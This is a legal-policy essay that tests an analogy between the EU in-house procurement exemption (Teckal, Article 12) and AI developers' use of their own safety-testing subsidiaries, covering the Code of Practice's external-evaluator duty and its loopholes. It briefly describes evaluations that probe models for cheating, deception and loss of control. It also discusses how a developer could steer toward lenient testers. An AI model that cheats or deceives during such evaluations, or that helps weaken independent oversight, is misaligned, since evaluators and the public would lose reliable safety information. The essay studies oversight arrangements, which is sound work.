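# The EU in-house procurement exemption as a model for AI developers' own safety testers, and where the analogy breaks

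## The in-house exemption and AI safety testing in brief

In the EU, a public body that buys goods, services or building works above a certain value must normally advertise the contract and let suppliers compete for it. The in-house exemption lifts that duty when the body buys from a company that it controls and that works almost entirely for it. Lawyers also call it the Teckal exemption, after the 1999 judgment in which the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, set the first conditions. Municipal companies that collect waste or run buses often get their contracts this way.

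Developers of AI models face a superficially similar choice. Before they release a model, they need to know whether it can do dangerous things, and they can leave the testing to their own staff, set up a company for it or hire outsiders. No published proposal appears to apply the in-house exemption to that choice, so the analogy is constructed here to test how far it holds. Procurement law sets detailed conditions for when a public body may deal with its own company without competition, and each condition can be examined for what it would mean for a developer and its own tester.

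### Why public bodies must tender

Public authorities in the EU spend around €2.6 trillion a year on procurement, or 15% of GDP, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*. Without procurement rules, officials might favour a friend's firm, and even honest ones would have no rival offers to compare prices against. Authorities would also tend to buy from suppliers they already know, which would weaken the single market because a Portuguese firm might never hear of a Danish contract. *The application of EU public procurement law to relations between contracting authorities* (European Commission staff, 2011) gives the aim of the rules as competition for public contracts among suppliers across the whole internal market.

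The duty falls on contracting authorities, meaning public bodies and the bodies they finance or control, and applies in full only above set contract values. The draft regulation that follows the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* of summer 2026 sets these at €216,000 for supplies and services that a city buys and €5,404,000 for building works. Cheaper contracts still fall under the general principles of equal treatment and non-discrimination if companies in other member states might want them. Giving a contract to a chosen supplier without a competitive procedure (a direct award) therefore needs a legal ground.

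The duty to tender arises only when an authority contracts to pay a different legal person for something, whether that person is private or public. Commission staff give the example of a city that runs its buses through its own transport department. The drivers are on the city's payroll and the department is not a separate legal person, so there is no contract to put out to tender.

Now suppose the city turns the department into a limited company and keeps all the shares. The same drivers drive the same buses, but the city and the company are separate legal persons with a contract between them. If the city must put that contract out to tender, it has lost the freedom to do its own work merely by changing the department's legal form. But if it can award the contract without a tender, other authorities may be tempted to buy a small stake in a favourite supplier and claim the same exemption.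 The Court of Justice needed a rule that avoided both outcomes.

### The Teckal case

Viano is a small municipality in the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna. Until 1997 a private company, Teckal, supplied it with fuel and serviced its heating systems. In May of that year, according to the summary of *Teckal Srl v Comune di Viano* (case C-107/98), Viano moved the work to AGAC without inviting other offers. AGAC was a consortium that Viano and other municipalities had set up for energy and environmental services. Teckal argued in the regional administrative court that Viano should have held a tender. Viano replied that it had decided to do the work itself, through a body that existed for that purpose.

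The Italian court asked the Court of Justice about a clause in the EU's directive on public service contracts that exempted awards to another contracting authority with an exclusive right to provide the service. The Court found that Viano was mainly buying goods, namely fuel, and the directive on goods had no such clause. That left the more basic question of whether there was a contract between two separate persons at all.

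Georges Cosmas, the Advocate General (a member of the Court who gives the judges an advisory opinion), doubted that AGAC could count as part of Viano, as Roberto Caranta recounts in his chapter of Comba and Treumer's *The In-House Providing in European Law* (2010). Cosmas accepted that an authority may supply itself from its own resources. But Viano held less than 1% of the AGAC consortium, and he thought it unlikely that so small a member could direct AGAC as it would an internal body. He also feared that letting authorities bypass the rules by buying from separate entities under their control, whether absolute or only relative, would "open the floodgates for forms of evasion".

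The judges held that, in principle, an authority must put a contract out to tender whenever the other party is a legally distinct person. They allowed one exception, which requires two conditions to be met. The authority must exercise over the other body a control "similar to that which it exercises over its own departments", and that body must carry out "the essential part of its activities" with the authority or authorities that control it.

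The Court left the Italian judges to apply the test. In 2001, according to Commission staff, Italy's highest administrative court concluded that AGAC was an in-house company of Viano, even though Viano held only a tiny stake. The wording "authority or authorities" had allowed for several municipalities controlling a company together, and the Court of Justice later confirmed that they can.

Caranta describes such a company as distinct from its owner in form but not in substance. On this view, the procurement rules do not apply when an authority uses its own company, because it has not gone to the market, so the exemption is not strictly an exception to them. Caranta adds that judges should still read the exemption as narrowly as they would an exception. A company qualifies by being dependent on its owner, so AGAC could take the work without a tender only if it was, in substance, part of Viano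 and its neighbours.

### The three tests in today's law

The EU's legislators later wrote the case law into Article 12 of European Parliament and Council *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014), the general directive on public procurement. They put a number on the "essential part" of a company's activities, and they added a rule on shareholders that the Court had developed in the years after Teckal. A contract falls outside the directive if it passes all three of these tests:

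1. Under the control test, the authority must control the company in a way similar to its control of its own departments.
2. Under the activity test, more than 80% of the company's activities must be tasks that the authority, or other bodies under its control, entrusted to it.
3. Under the private capital ban, the company may have no direct private shareholders, apart from holdings that national law requires and that bring neither control, nor a veto, nor decisive influence.

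The reason for the exemption is in the directive's fifth recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose. Nothing in the directive obliges member states to contract out services that they wish to provide themselves. The Court has repeatedly held that a public authority may perform its tasks with its own administrative, technical and other resources. A city may therefore give the work to its own bus company because the work is the city's to do, even if a private company would be better or cheaper. This matters for any attempt to borrow the exemption, since the three tests establish whose resources a company belongs to and do not measure the quality of its work.

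### The 2026 proposal and the quarrel over it

On 9 September 2026 the Commission adopted a proposal for a single Public Procurement Regulation, which would replace Directive 2014/24/EU and the separate directives on utilities and concessions. The proposal now goes to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, according to the press release reproduced in Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)* (2026). The new rules would apply only two years after their entry into force, according to *From three Directives to one Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. Article 12 will therefore govern in-house contracts for some time.

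The Commission says that in-house contracts "remain fully excluded" from the procurement rules under its proposal. It also wants to let local and regional authorities share their own resources with each other without tendering, even when one authority's only contribution is payment.

It is less clear whether the three tests will remain unchanged. Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026) reported in July that a draft had leaked and warned that its content might still change, perhaps a great deal. The Commission's pre-adoption draft puts the in-house rule in Article 11 and keeps Article 12's control test and 80% figure. But if the company belongs to a group with consolidated accounts, the 80% would apply to the whole group's turnover, so a sister company's sales on the open market could disqualify it. The permitted private holdings would narrow to those that are "strictly necessary"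 and clearly identified in national law. The company would have to be in the same member state as the authority, which Article 12 does not require, and the authority would have to publish the award within 30 days.

The draft therefore leaves the control test unchanged and tightens the other two. The adopted wording may differ, because the Commission evidently kept working on this part of the text after the draft, which does not include the new freedom to share resources for payment. The direction of the changes is still informative, since private competitors had asked for at least one of them.

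Those competitors had been organising since January, when FEAD (2026), the association of Europe's private waste management companies, called for the group turnover rule, a threshold of 100% instead of 80%, and above all a "competition test". Under this test, an authority could use its own company only after a public assessment had found no private firm able to do the job. Recycling Magazine's *Industry groups call for procurement reform* reported that five more associations joined in May, including the employers' federation BusinessEurope and the small-business association SMEunited. FEAD's *Joint statement for stronger competition in public procurement* (2026) also demands that each authority claiming joint control hold a significant minimum shareholding, a requirement that Viano's stake of less than 1% would not have met. The signatories also object to in-house companies that lack the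 staff for a task and pass it on to private subcontractors.

At present, an authority that meets the three conditions has a right to keep work in-house without further justification. Under FEAD's competition test, it could do so only where the market could not provide that work.

In its *Statement on Public-Public Cooperation and In-House Provision*, the Council of European Municipalities and Regions, an umbrella for 60 national associations, "strongly opposes" any further restriction. It bases its legal argument on the Court's case law and on Protocol 26 to the EU treaties, which recognises local authorities' wide discretion in organising public services. Its practical argument is that nobody has produced data showing that in-house provision systematically distorts competition or lowers quality. VÖWG's *Joint Statement on Effective, Resilient and Cooperative Public Procurement* (2026), which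 several organisations signed in the summer, takes the same position.

Neither side's evidence is strong. FEAD reports that 68% of municipal waste collection in Latvia goes to in-house companies, and that public enterprises collect an estimated 57.5% of Germany's residual household waste. Those figures measure how much work is closed to private bidders, not whether residents pay more or get worse service. CEMR cites lower water tariffs and better service after Paris and Berlin took back their waterworks, but it chose those two cities itself. Its Swedish figures are more useful. Companies owned by Swedish municipalities and regions advertised 4,312 of the country's 18,015 procurement procedures in 2025, so a good deal of the money that goes to public companies reaches private suppliers through those companies' own tenders.

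The municipalities welcomed the European Parliament's 2025 resolution on public procurement and quote its line on safeguarding the freedom and autonomy of public authorities. FEAD and its allies were troubled by the resolution because MEPs wanted to exempt cooperation between authorities without further restrictive conditions.

The Commission's proposal has not settled the matter. On the day it came out, Antonio Ciucci of the Italian builders' association listed the use of in-house companies among its main problems, in an interview summarised in ANCE's *Appalti, Ciucci al Sole 24 Ore* (2026). Some governments are also acting before the EU does. Krogerus' *Proposed Amendments to Finland's Public Procurement Rules* (2026) reports that Finland's government published a bill with its own in-house restrictions in February 2026, after the Chancellor of Justice had intervened over whether those in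 an earlier draft were constitutional.

### Who tests an AI model

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what dangerous things an AI model can do or tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold. Testers might give the model a practice network and see whether it can break in. They might pressure it to finish a task and watch for cheating or deception, or spend days trying to talk it out of its refusals. A developer may hold a model back or add safeguards because of the results, so it has a commercial interest in what the testers find.

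Testers differ in their relation to the developer. An internal unit is a team inside the developer's own legal entity. An affiliated evaluator is a separate model-testing company that the developer or its group owns or controls. An independent external evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. This last definition comes from the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary code of July 2025, which providers of general-purpose AI models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act.

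The internal unit corresponds to the city's transport department in the bus example, and the independent external evaluator to an outside firm that might win a tender. The affiliated evaluator corresponds to AGAC, because it is formally separate but perhaps not separate in substance. It is the only one of the three that needs to be tested against the Teckal conditions.

A city can give a contract to its own company without a tender because the company depends on the city. In a safety tester, the same dependence worries people, because the developer would like its model to pass. A company that met all three conditions might be a good choice for running buses but a poor one for telling its owner, and everyone else, that a product is dangerous. How serious this problem is depends on what the testing is for and who relies on the results.

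Suppose a private company, D, builds general-purpose AI models. D owns all the shares in T, which only does safety evaluations, and T owns all the shares in U, which specialises in testing hacking ability. D is about to finish a new model and wants T to test it before release, with U doing the hacking tests. D does not intend to ask any other tester for an offer.

If D were a city, T would look like a far easier case than AGAC, since D owns all of T, while Viano held less than 1% of the consortium. But the example specifies only who owns T. It leaves open who appoints T's directors, whether T also sells its services to D's rivals, and who D's own shareholders are. The answer under the three tests can depend on any of these facts.

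## Whether AI developers must open safety testing to competition

D does not need the in-house exemption, because EU procurement law never obliges it to hold a tender. That duty falls on contracting authorities, and a privately owned AI developer is almost never one. Procurement law therefore leaves D free to hire T, a rival of T or nobody. The exemption matters directly only to the few developers and buyers of AI testing that are in the public sector. Private developers have other duties that affect which testers they choose, and the most specific is in the Code of Practice.

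### Who counts as a contracting authority

Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) defines contracting authorities as the state, regional and local authorities, "bodies governed by public law", and associations of any of these. A company can only come in as a body governed by public law, for which it must meet three conditions:

1. Its founders set it up for the specific purpose of meeting needs in the general interest that have no industrial or commercial character.
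2. It has legal personality.
3. Public authorities, or other bodies governed by public law, provide most of its finance, supervise its management, or appoint more than half of its administrative, managerial or supervisory board.

An organisation must meet all the conditions to fall within the definition. Any one of the three links to the state is enough to meet the last condition.

D has legal personality but fails the other two conditions. It sells access to its models for profit, private investors finance it, and its shareholders choose the board. The directive's tenth recital excludes any body that operates in normal market conditions, aims to make a profit and bears its own losses. A public-spirited mission would not change this. Some AI developers are public benefit corporations, a US company form whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, but they still compete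 for customers and bear their own losses.

Government money could change whether a developer must open its safety testing to competition, but not all of it counts. In the *University of Cambridge* case (C-380/98, 2000), the Court of Justice read public financing "for the most part" as more than half. It also counted only money that a public body gives without receiving a specific service in return. A research grant therefore counts, but a defence ministry's payment for access to a model does not, so a developer could earn most of its revenue by selling to ministries and still not be publicly financed in this sense.

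According to Rokita (2015) in *Law of Public Contracts*, the Court's guiding principle is that the definition should cover every entity that might favour its own country's industry when it buys. A private company has less reason to do that, since its owners lose money if it picks a worse or more expensive supplier. This reasoning works for fuel and bus services but less well for safety testing, where a lenient supplier might save the owners money and leave the public with the risk.

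### Public developers and public buyers

Some AI developers are publicly owned. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which built Spain's ALIA language models, is a consortium of the Spanish government (60%), the Catalan government (30%) and the Polytechnic University of Catalonia (10%). It very probably meets all three conditions. If it wanted a company to run €300,000 worth of safety evaluations on an ALIA model, it would normally have to hold a tender. If it set up its own testing company instead, it could rely on the in-house exemption, provided the company passed the three tests in Article 12.

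The centre's contracts might also fall outside the directive under Article 14, which covers research and development services. The directive applies to a contract for these services only if the authority pays the whole cost and keeps the benefits exclusively for its own use. The centre could therefore commission research into new evaluation methods without a tender if it shared the results with everyone. Routine testing with existing tools would be harder to present as research.

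Public ownership alone does not determine whether a developer is a contracting authority. A commercial developer wholly owned by a government might not be one if it still competed for customers at its own risk, because it would still be meeting commercial needs.

Procurement rules may differ between participants in a mixed project such as OpenEuroLLM, in which universities, computing centres and private companies use EU funding to build open language models for European languages. The universities and centres may be contracting authorities, while the companies generally are not. The companies need not advertise contracts across Europe, but the standard EU grant agreement still requires them to seek the best value for money and avoid conflicts of interest when they buy services with the grant.

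Public bodies also buy AI testing without developing any models. A ministry that wants an outside company to test a chatbot before its staff use it is a contracting authority, and must hold a tender if the contract is worth more than €140,000, a lower threshold than the one for cities. EU institutions follow separate rules, the Financial Regulation, which also generally require competition. In July 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened a tender worth about €9 million for technical assistance on AI safety. Some of its six lots covered the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. The AI Office therefore had to invite offers for much the same service that D can order from its own subsidiary.

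The Commission has more freedom when it appoints an outside expert to evaluate a particular model on its behalf. The rules are in an implementing regulation that entered into force on 10 August 2026, reproduced in *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The Commission normally chooses experts through an open call for expressions of interest. It can use such a call to draw up a standing list, then pick from the list without another selection procedure. It can also run a procurement procedure under the Financial Regulation, or directly appoint a member of its scientific panel, which has 60 members according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

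Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether they share ownership, governance, management, staff or resources with an AI provider. It must also consider any contract between the expert and a provider during at least the previous twelve months. T could hardly pass this check. Even an outside evaluator that D had paid to test its last model might have trouble passing, which could be a problem because there are few qualified testers. Under the regulation, neither kind of link automatically disqualifies an expert, so much will depend on how strictly the Commission applies the rules.

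### The Code of Practice's search duty

The closest thing to a duty on private developers to look for outside testers is Appendix 3.5 of the Code's chapter on safety and security. The chapter covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the chapter's obligations, according to their statement before the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

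A developer that has signed the chapter must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts such a model on the market. For each systemic risk, it must have independent external evaluators test the model "in addition to internal model evaluations". The Code lists four risks that every signatory must consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
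- harmful manipulation

D can therefore give all its internal testing to T without seeking other offers. But it cannot present T as the external evaluator, because the Code's definition of independence excludes a company that D owns. A city that holds a tender may end up hiring an outside firm instead of its own company, but under the Code the external evaluator works in addition to T.

The outside evaluator must have expertise in the risk and experience of model evaluation, follow information security protocols, and agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see. The developer must give it adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, that access includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluator's test inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission.

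A developer does not need external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well, which is presumed if the developer built it. The new model must not raise any materially different risk scenarios. It must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. The developer must also know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

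D could probably use this exception for a smaller, cheaper version of a model it had already assessed. It could hardly use it for a new flagship, because a flagship's main selling point is usually that it is more capable than the last one. But D itself compares the models, and the people who run the benchmarks may well work for T, so an affiliated evaluator could help decide whether an independent one ever examines the model.

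Under the other exception, a developer may go ahead without external evaluators if it fails to appoint qualified ones despite "early search efforts" and prompt notice to those it has identified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days only as an example, so writing to every known evaluator might also count. The Code does not define what counts as failure. If a qualified evaluator applies and D finds its price too high or its contract terms unacceptable, D could argue that it has failed to appoint anyone, and the AI Office would have to decide whether to accept that.

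Procurement law has a partly similar exception. If a tender attracts no suitable offers, Article 32 of the directive lets the authority negotiate directly with a supplier of its choice, as long as it does not substantially change the original terms. The authority can then still buy the fuel or buses it needs, whereas a developer that finds no suitable external evaluator may release its model without external evaluation. It must, however, take the resulting uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

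The timing gives developers a reason to search for evaluators early. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so a 20-day call followed by 20 days of testing would take eight weeks, not counting contract negotiations. A developer could avoid the delay by choosing evaluators for several future models at once, which Appendix 3.5 does not appear to forbid.

Even a developer that follows the Code's example exactly will not have held a tender. An authority that holds one must treat all bidders equally and publish the criteria it will use to choose the winner. Appendix 3.5 sets minimum qualifications but no award criteria, so D could pick the qualified applicant it expected to be least troublesome. It could also tell a favourite about the model months before it told anyone else. A losing bidder for a public contract can ask a court or review body to set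 the award aside, but the Code gives a rejected evaluator no such remedy. The AI Act gives companies that build on a model a right to complain about its provider, but it does not give evaluators an equivalent right.

These gaps make sense if the aim is to protect people from dangerous models, because it then matters much more that someone competent and independent tests the model than which evaluator gets the work. The gaps are more troubling if developers learn to choose lenient testers, since fair competition among evaluators would have made that harder.

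The chapter makes testing more open after release. Under its Measure 3.5, signatories commit to giving an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the model. They also commit to publishing their criteria for judging applications, though here too the developer writes the criteria. Several evaluators can have access at the same time, so there need not be a single winner.

### What signatories and the AI Office have done

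The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists twenty-one organisations that had signed the whole Code by September 2026. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with many smaller firms that the safety chapter is unlikely to cover. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Bertuzzi's (2025) *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* reported that Meta had declined to sign. Meta was still missing from the list a year later, as were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

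Developers that do not sign the Code must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. They may have more room than signatories to rely on internal testing. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* quotes the Act's recital 114, which refers to testing models "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". A developer in Meta's position could argue that thorough internal testing is enough. If D had not signed the Code, it might try to satisfy the Act with T's work alone, although the AI Office could decide that this was not "appropriate".

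It is hard to tell how faithfully signatories have followed Appendix 3.5. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared eight developers against it in November 2025, but four of the eight had not signed the chapter, and newer models have since overtaken all those it covered. The signatories in that group did use outside testers. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 describes tests by METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofit evaluators. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes tests by Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Across the industry, some outside testers have had no access before release, some less than a week, and some more than 20 business days.

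Developers seem mostly to work with evaluators they already know. OpenAI invited experts to apply to a red-teaming network in 2023, and Anthropic invited proposals for third-party evaluations in 2024, so a public call is feasible. But both came before the Code, and neither sought someone to test a particular model before its release. No signatory appears to have published the kind of call that Appendix 3.5 describes.

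METR has tried to make compliance easier by putting its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) in the public domain so that any developer can copy it. The framework is structured to follow the Code and includes a part on independent external assessors.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require a developer to reduce risks. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. But the Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first choice, and says in an FAQ on the European Commission's AI Act help site that in this respect "nothing changes in August". It intends to reserve its formal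 powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. No formal decision on Appendix 3.5 appears to be public yet.

The Office was also still deciding whom it would accept as an external evaluator. In June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, provisionally planned for mid-July, on the independence and qualifications such evaluators should have. The Office may have started gently partly because it would be awkward to punish a developer for choosing an unsuitable evaluator before settling what makes one suitable, though it has not given this as a reason.

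### What US law and bills say about outside testers

US state law leaves developers freer than the Code does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. The act does not define "third party", so it is unclear whether D could count T as one. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to follow the Californian text closely, takes effect in January 2027.

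The federal proposals of autumn 2026 would give the government a larger role. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news outlet Transformer, describes three major ones, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could test D's model regardless of D's arrangement with T. In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would not require evaluators to be licensed.

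### Competition law inside a corporate group

A rival of T that wanted D's business might turn to competition law instead. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between undertakings (roughly, businesses) that restrict competition. A contract that sent all of D's testing to T would shut out other evaluators, so the ban might seem to apply.

The ban on anticompetitive agreements generally does not apply between a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls, because the Court treats them as a single economic unit, which cannot make an agreement with itself. In *Viho v Commission* (1996), a Dutch wholesaler complained that the pen maker Parker had told its subsidiaries to sell only in their own territories. The Court held that the ban did not apply because the subsidiaries had no real freedom to decide their own market conduct. In later cases it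 has presumed that a parent decisively influences any subsidiary it wholly owns. D, T and U would therefore almost certainly count as one undertaking.

The single-economic-unit doctrine is in some ways a better model for D than the Teckal case. Under both, a contract between two legal persons falls outside the rules because one of them controls the other. Unlike Teckal, the doctrine has no 80% threshold and no ban on private capital, so it does not matter how much work T does for outsiders or who owns D's shares. But the doctrine covers only agreements within the group. If D and two rival developers agreed to send all their testing to one evaluator, Article 101 could apply.

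Article 102, which bans the abuse of a dominant position, has no such gap, because a company can abuse its dominance without making an agreement with anyone. But D would first have to be dominant, which is far from obvious in a market where several developers compete. Even a dominant company is often allowed to favour its own services. In 2024 the Court upheld the Commission's €2.4 billion fine on Google for promoting its own price-comparison service in search results, but said that whether such favouritism is an abuse depends on the circumstances, including the market and the means used.

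If D simply had T test its models before release, a complaint would probably fail, since companies routinely do work for themselves. A complaint would be more plausible if D's business customers wanted independent test reports, and D gave T deep access to its models while refusing the same access to T's competitors. D would then be using its control over its models to win customers for T in a separate market for evaluations.

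The Court recently considered how Article 102 applies to a public body that chooses its own company, in a dispute over rubbish collection in the Latvian city of Jelgava. Since 2004, the city had given the work to Jelgavas komunālie pakalpojumi without a tender, under what it called the in-house procedure. According to the Competition Council of Latvia, the conditions for an in-house award were not met because the city owned only 51% of the company and a private waste firm, KULK, owned the other 49%. Latvian law required contracts of this sort to end by July 2013, but the city continued the arrangement. The Council found that the city had closed the market to competitors for more than seven years and fined it €51,123 for abuse of dominance.

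The Council reasoned that because the exemption treats a city that uses its own company as doing the work itself, Jelgava was carrying on a business and had to obey the competition rules. Organising waste collection is a public duty that the law imposes on the city, and Latvia's highest court doubted that a city choosing how to perform it was acting as a market participant. The Supreme Court of Latvia's *Senate refers case on abuse of dominant position to Court of Justice* (2025) reports that the judges also noted that a misuse of this power could be examined as a breach of procurement law. They referred the question to the Court of Justice as case C-11/25.

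On 10 September 2026 the Court of Justice sided with the city of Jelgava. According to MLex's *Latvian city waste contract didn't break EU antitrust rules* (2026), the court held that Jelgava was carrying out its public duties, not an economic activity, when it awarded the contract, and that Article 102 does not in principle apply to a municipality acting as a public authority.

D could not use this defence. No law gives it the public task of organising AI safety testing, and it tests its models to sell them. In *FENIN v Commission* (2006), the Court held that whether a purchase counts as economic activity depends on how the buyer uses what it buys. Spanish hospitals that bought medical supplies for a free public health service were therefore not acting as businesses. D buys testing for a commercial product, so the competition rules apply to it in full. But D need not hold a tender, so an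 evaluator it passed over would have to prove both that D is dominant and that it abused its position, whereas one passed over by Jelgava could have gone to court over the missing tender.

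## The control test: who directs the tester

D owns all of T, but EU procurement law treats full ownership as evidence of control, not as proof. Under Article 12(1) of the European Parliament and Council directive, a city controls a company as it controls its own departments only if it has "a decisive influence over both strategic objectives and significant decisions". A city that owns every share can still fail this test, for example if it sets the company's mission but cannot stop the board from taking on a ruinous loan.

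### Two towns that owned their companies and did not control them

The wording comes from a dispute about a car park. Brixen, a small town in northern Italy, ran its water supply, waste disposal and heating through a municipal undertaking called Stadtwerke Brixen. In 2001 it converted the undertaking into a company limited by shares and kept all the shares. A little over a year later it gave the company a nine-year contract to run a car park of about 200 spaces, which the town had managed itself for more than ten years. The company took over the town's parking staff, kept the parking fees and paid the town €151,700 a year. Parking Brixen, a private firm that ran another car park there, went to court because the town had not held a tender.

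The town replied that it completely controlled the company, and it had a fair case on paper, since it also had the right to appoint most of the board. The European Court of Justice's *Parking Brixen GmbH v Gemeinde Brixen and Stadtwerke Brixen AG* (2005) went against it all the same. The judges found that the company had become "market-oriented, which renders the municipality's control tenuous". They pointed to five features:

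- It was now a company limited by shares.
- It had moved into new fields, including transport and telecommunications.
- It could work anywhere in Italy and abroad.
- The town had to admit other shareholders before long, because Italian law let it remain the sole owner for only two years.
- The board ran the company with practically no supervision, and could give guarantees of up to €5 million without asking the shareholders.

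The Court weighed these features together, so the judgment does not settle whether the board's freedom would have been enough by itself. The European Court of Justice's *Carbotermo SpA and Consorzio Alisei v Comune di Busto Arsizio* (2006) comes closer to an answer. Busto Arsizio, a town near Milan, invited bids for an €8.45 million contract to heat its buildings, then cancelled the tender and gave the work to a company called AGESP. The town owned 99.98% of a holding company, which owned all of AGESP. The statutes of both companies gave their boards the widest possible powers and reserved no special voting or control rights for the town.

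The town therefore had only the rights that company law gives any majority shareholder, and the Court thought these left "considerable limits" on its influence. The intermediate holding company could further weaken the town's control, depending on the circumstances. The Court concluded that the town did not control AGESP in the required way, provided the Italian judges confirmed the facts.

A majority shareholder can usually replace a company's directors, but a city controls its own transport department more directly, by giving it instructions that it follows. Whoever relies on the exemption must also prove that the conditions hold, so any doubt about who was in charge counts against the city.

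T's legal form would therefore matter. In Germany, the shareholders of a GmbH (a private limited company) can give its managers binding instructions, whereas the management board of an AG (a stock corporation) runs the company on its own responsibility. D could more easily show that it controls T if T were a GmbH.

The holding company is less of an obstacle now than it was in 2006, because Article 12(1) allows a city to exercise control through another company that it controls in the same way. D could control U through T if D had decisive influence over T and T had decisive influence over U. If either D or T had only ordinary shareholder rights, D would not control U.

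### Control shared between several owners

Viano held less than 1% of the consortium that supplied its fuel, so it clearly did not direct the consortium alone. In *Coditel Brabant* (2008), the European Court of Justice explained how such a small owner can pass the test. Uccle, a municipality in the Brussels region, had tried to sell its cable television network but considered the only admissible bid, from the network's former operator Coditel, too low. It instead joined Brutélé, a cooperative of municipalities, and put it in charge of the network without a tender. Uccle bought 76 shares in the cooperative and kept the right to leave at any time.

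Brutélé's governing council had the widest powers and set the subscription charges, so it was at least as powerful as the board in Brixen. Yet the Court was willing to accept that the municipalities controlled Brutélé. The council consisted of their representatives, Belgian law denied such cooperatives a commercial character, and Brutélé pursued no interest "distinct from that of the public authorities affiliated to it". A board can apparently have great freedom from the owners' meeting if the owners' representatives sit on it and the company exists only to serve the owners. Brixen also had the right to appoint directors, so that right cannot explain the difference between the two cases.

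The Court also held that control must be effective, but that members need not each exercise it alone. They can decide by majority vote, even though any one of them may be outvoted. If each had to control the cooperative alone, small municipalities could hardly ever award work to a shared company without a tender. In an earlier case, the Court had accepted that a public authority with only 0.25% of the shares might meet the control test.

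Brutélé was a cooperative, and it was unclear for a while whether small owners could also control an ordinary company limited by shares. The New Law Journal's *Sea Srl v Comune di Ponte Nossa* (2009) reports that the Court accepted in 2009 that they could. Ponte Nossa, a municipality in Lombardy, had given its waste collection to Setco, in which it held a minority of the shares. According to CMS Cameron McKenna's *ECJ Rules On Direct Contract Awards By Local Authorities*, such an owner must have decisive influence through its representatives on the company's bodies, and the company must work essentially for its owners and within their territory. European Commission staff add that the judges looked in detail at the owners' powers over Setco's managers, which went beyond the normal rules for such a company. Owners can therefore use a company's statutes to give themselves the control that company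 law does not, which Busto Arsizio had failed to do.

Three years later, in *Econord SpA v Comune di Cagno* (2012), the European Court of Justice set a limit on what counts as joint control. Two small municipalities had each bought a single share in a company that the city of Varese controlled. In a passage that the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells quotes, the judges warned against an interpretation that would make joint control meaningless. Each municipality had to hold some of the capital and play a part in the managing bodies, because control by the majority owner alone was not enough.

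Article 12(3) of the directive now sets three conditions for joint control:

1. The company's decision-making bodies consist of representatives of all the participating authorities, although one person may represent several of them.
2. The authorities can jointly exert decisive influence over the company's strategic objectives and significant decisions.
3. The company pursues no interests contrary to those of the authorities that control it.

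A municipal waste company meets the last condition easily because its owners all want the rubbish collected, but a safety tester might not. Suppose D and two rival developers set up a shared testing company, and it finds that D's new model can help attack a power grid. D may lose months of sales, and the rivals may gain them. But if D wanted to learn about the problem before its customers did, the bad result served its interests as well as a good one would have, and D could hardly complain that the company had acted against them.

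But this works only while the tester exists for its owners' benefit. If the tester also had a duty to the public, such as warning a regulator when an owner wanted to keep a result quiet, it would have an aim of its own, which would conflict with the owner's wishes whenever the duty was needed. The directive is somewhat more lenient here than the Court was in *Coditel*, because it rules out only interests contrary to the owners', not those that are merely distinct. Even so, outsiders would most want a tester that can act against its owners, and such a tester is hard to reconcile with the condition.

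Article 12(1) does not prohibit a company with a single owner from pursuing interests contrary to the owner's. The legislators may have thought this condition unnecessary, because a company under one owner's decisive influence could not pursue such interests for long.

### Finland's 10% rule

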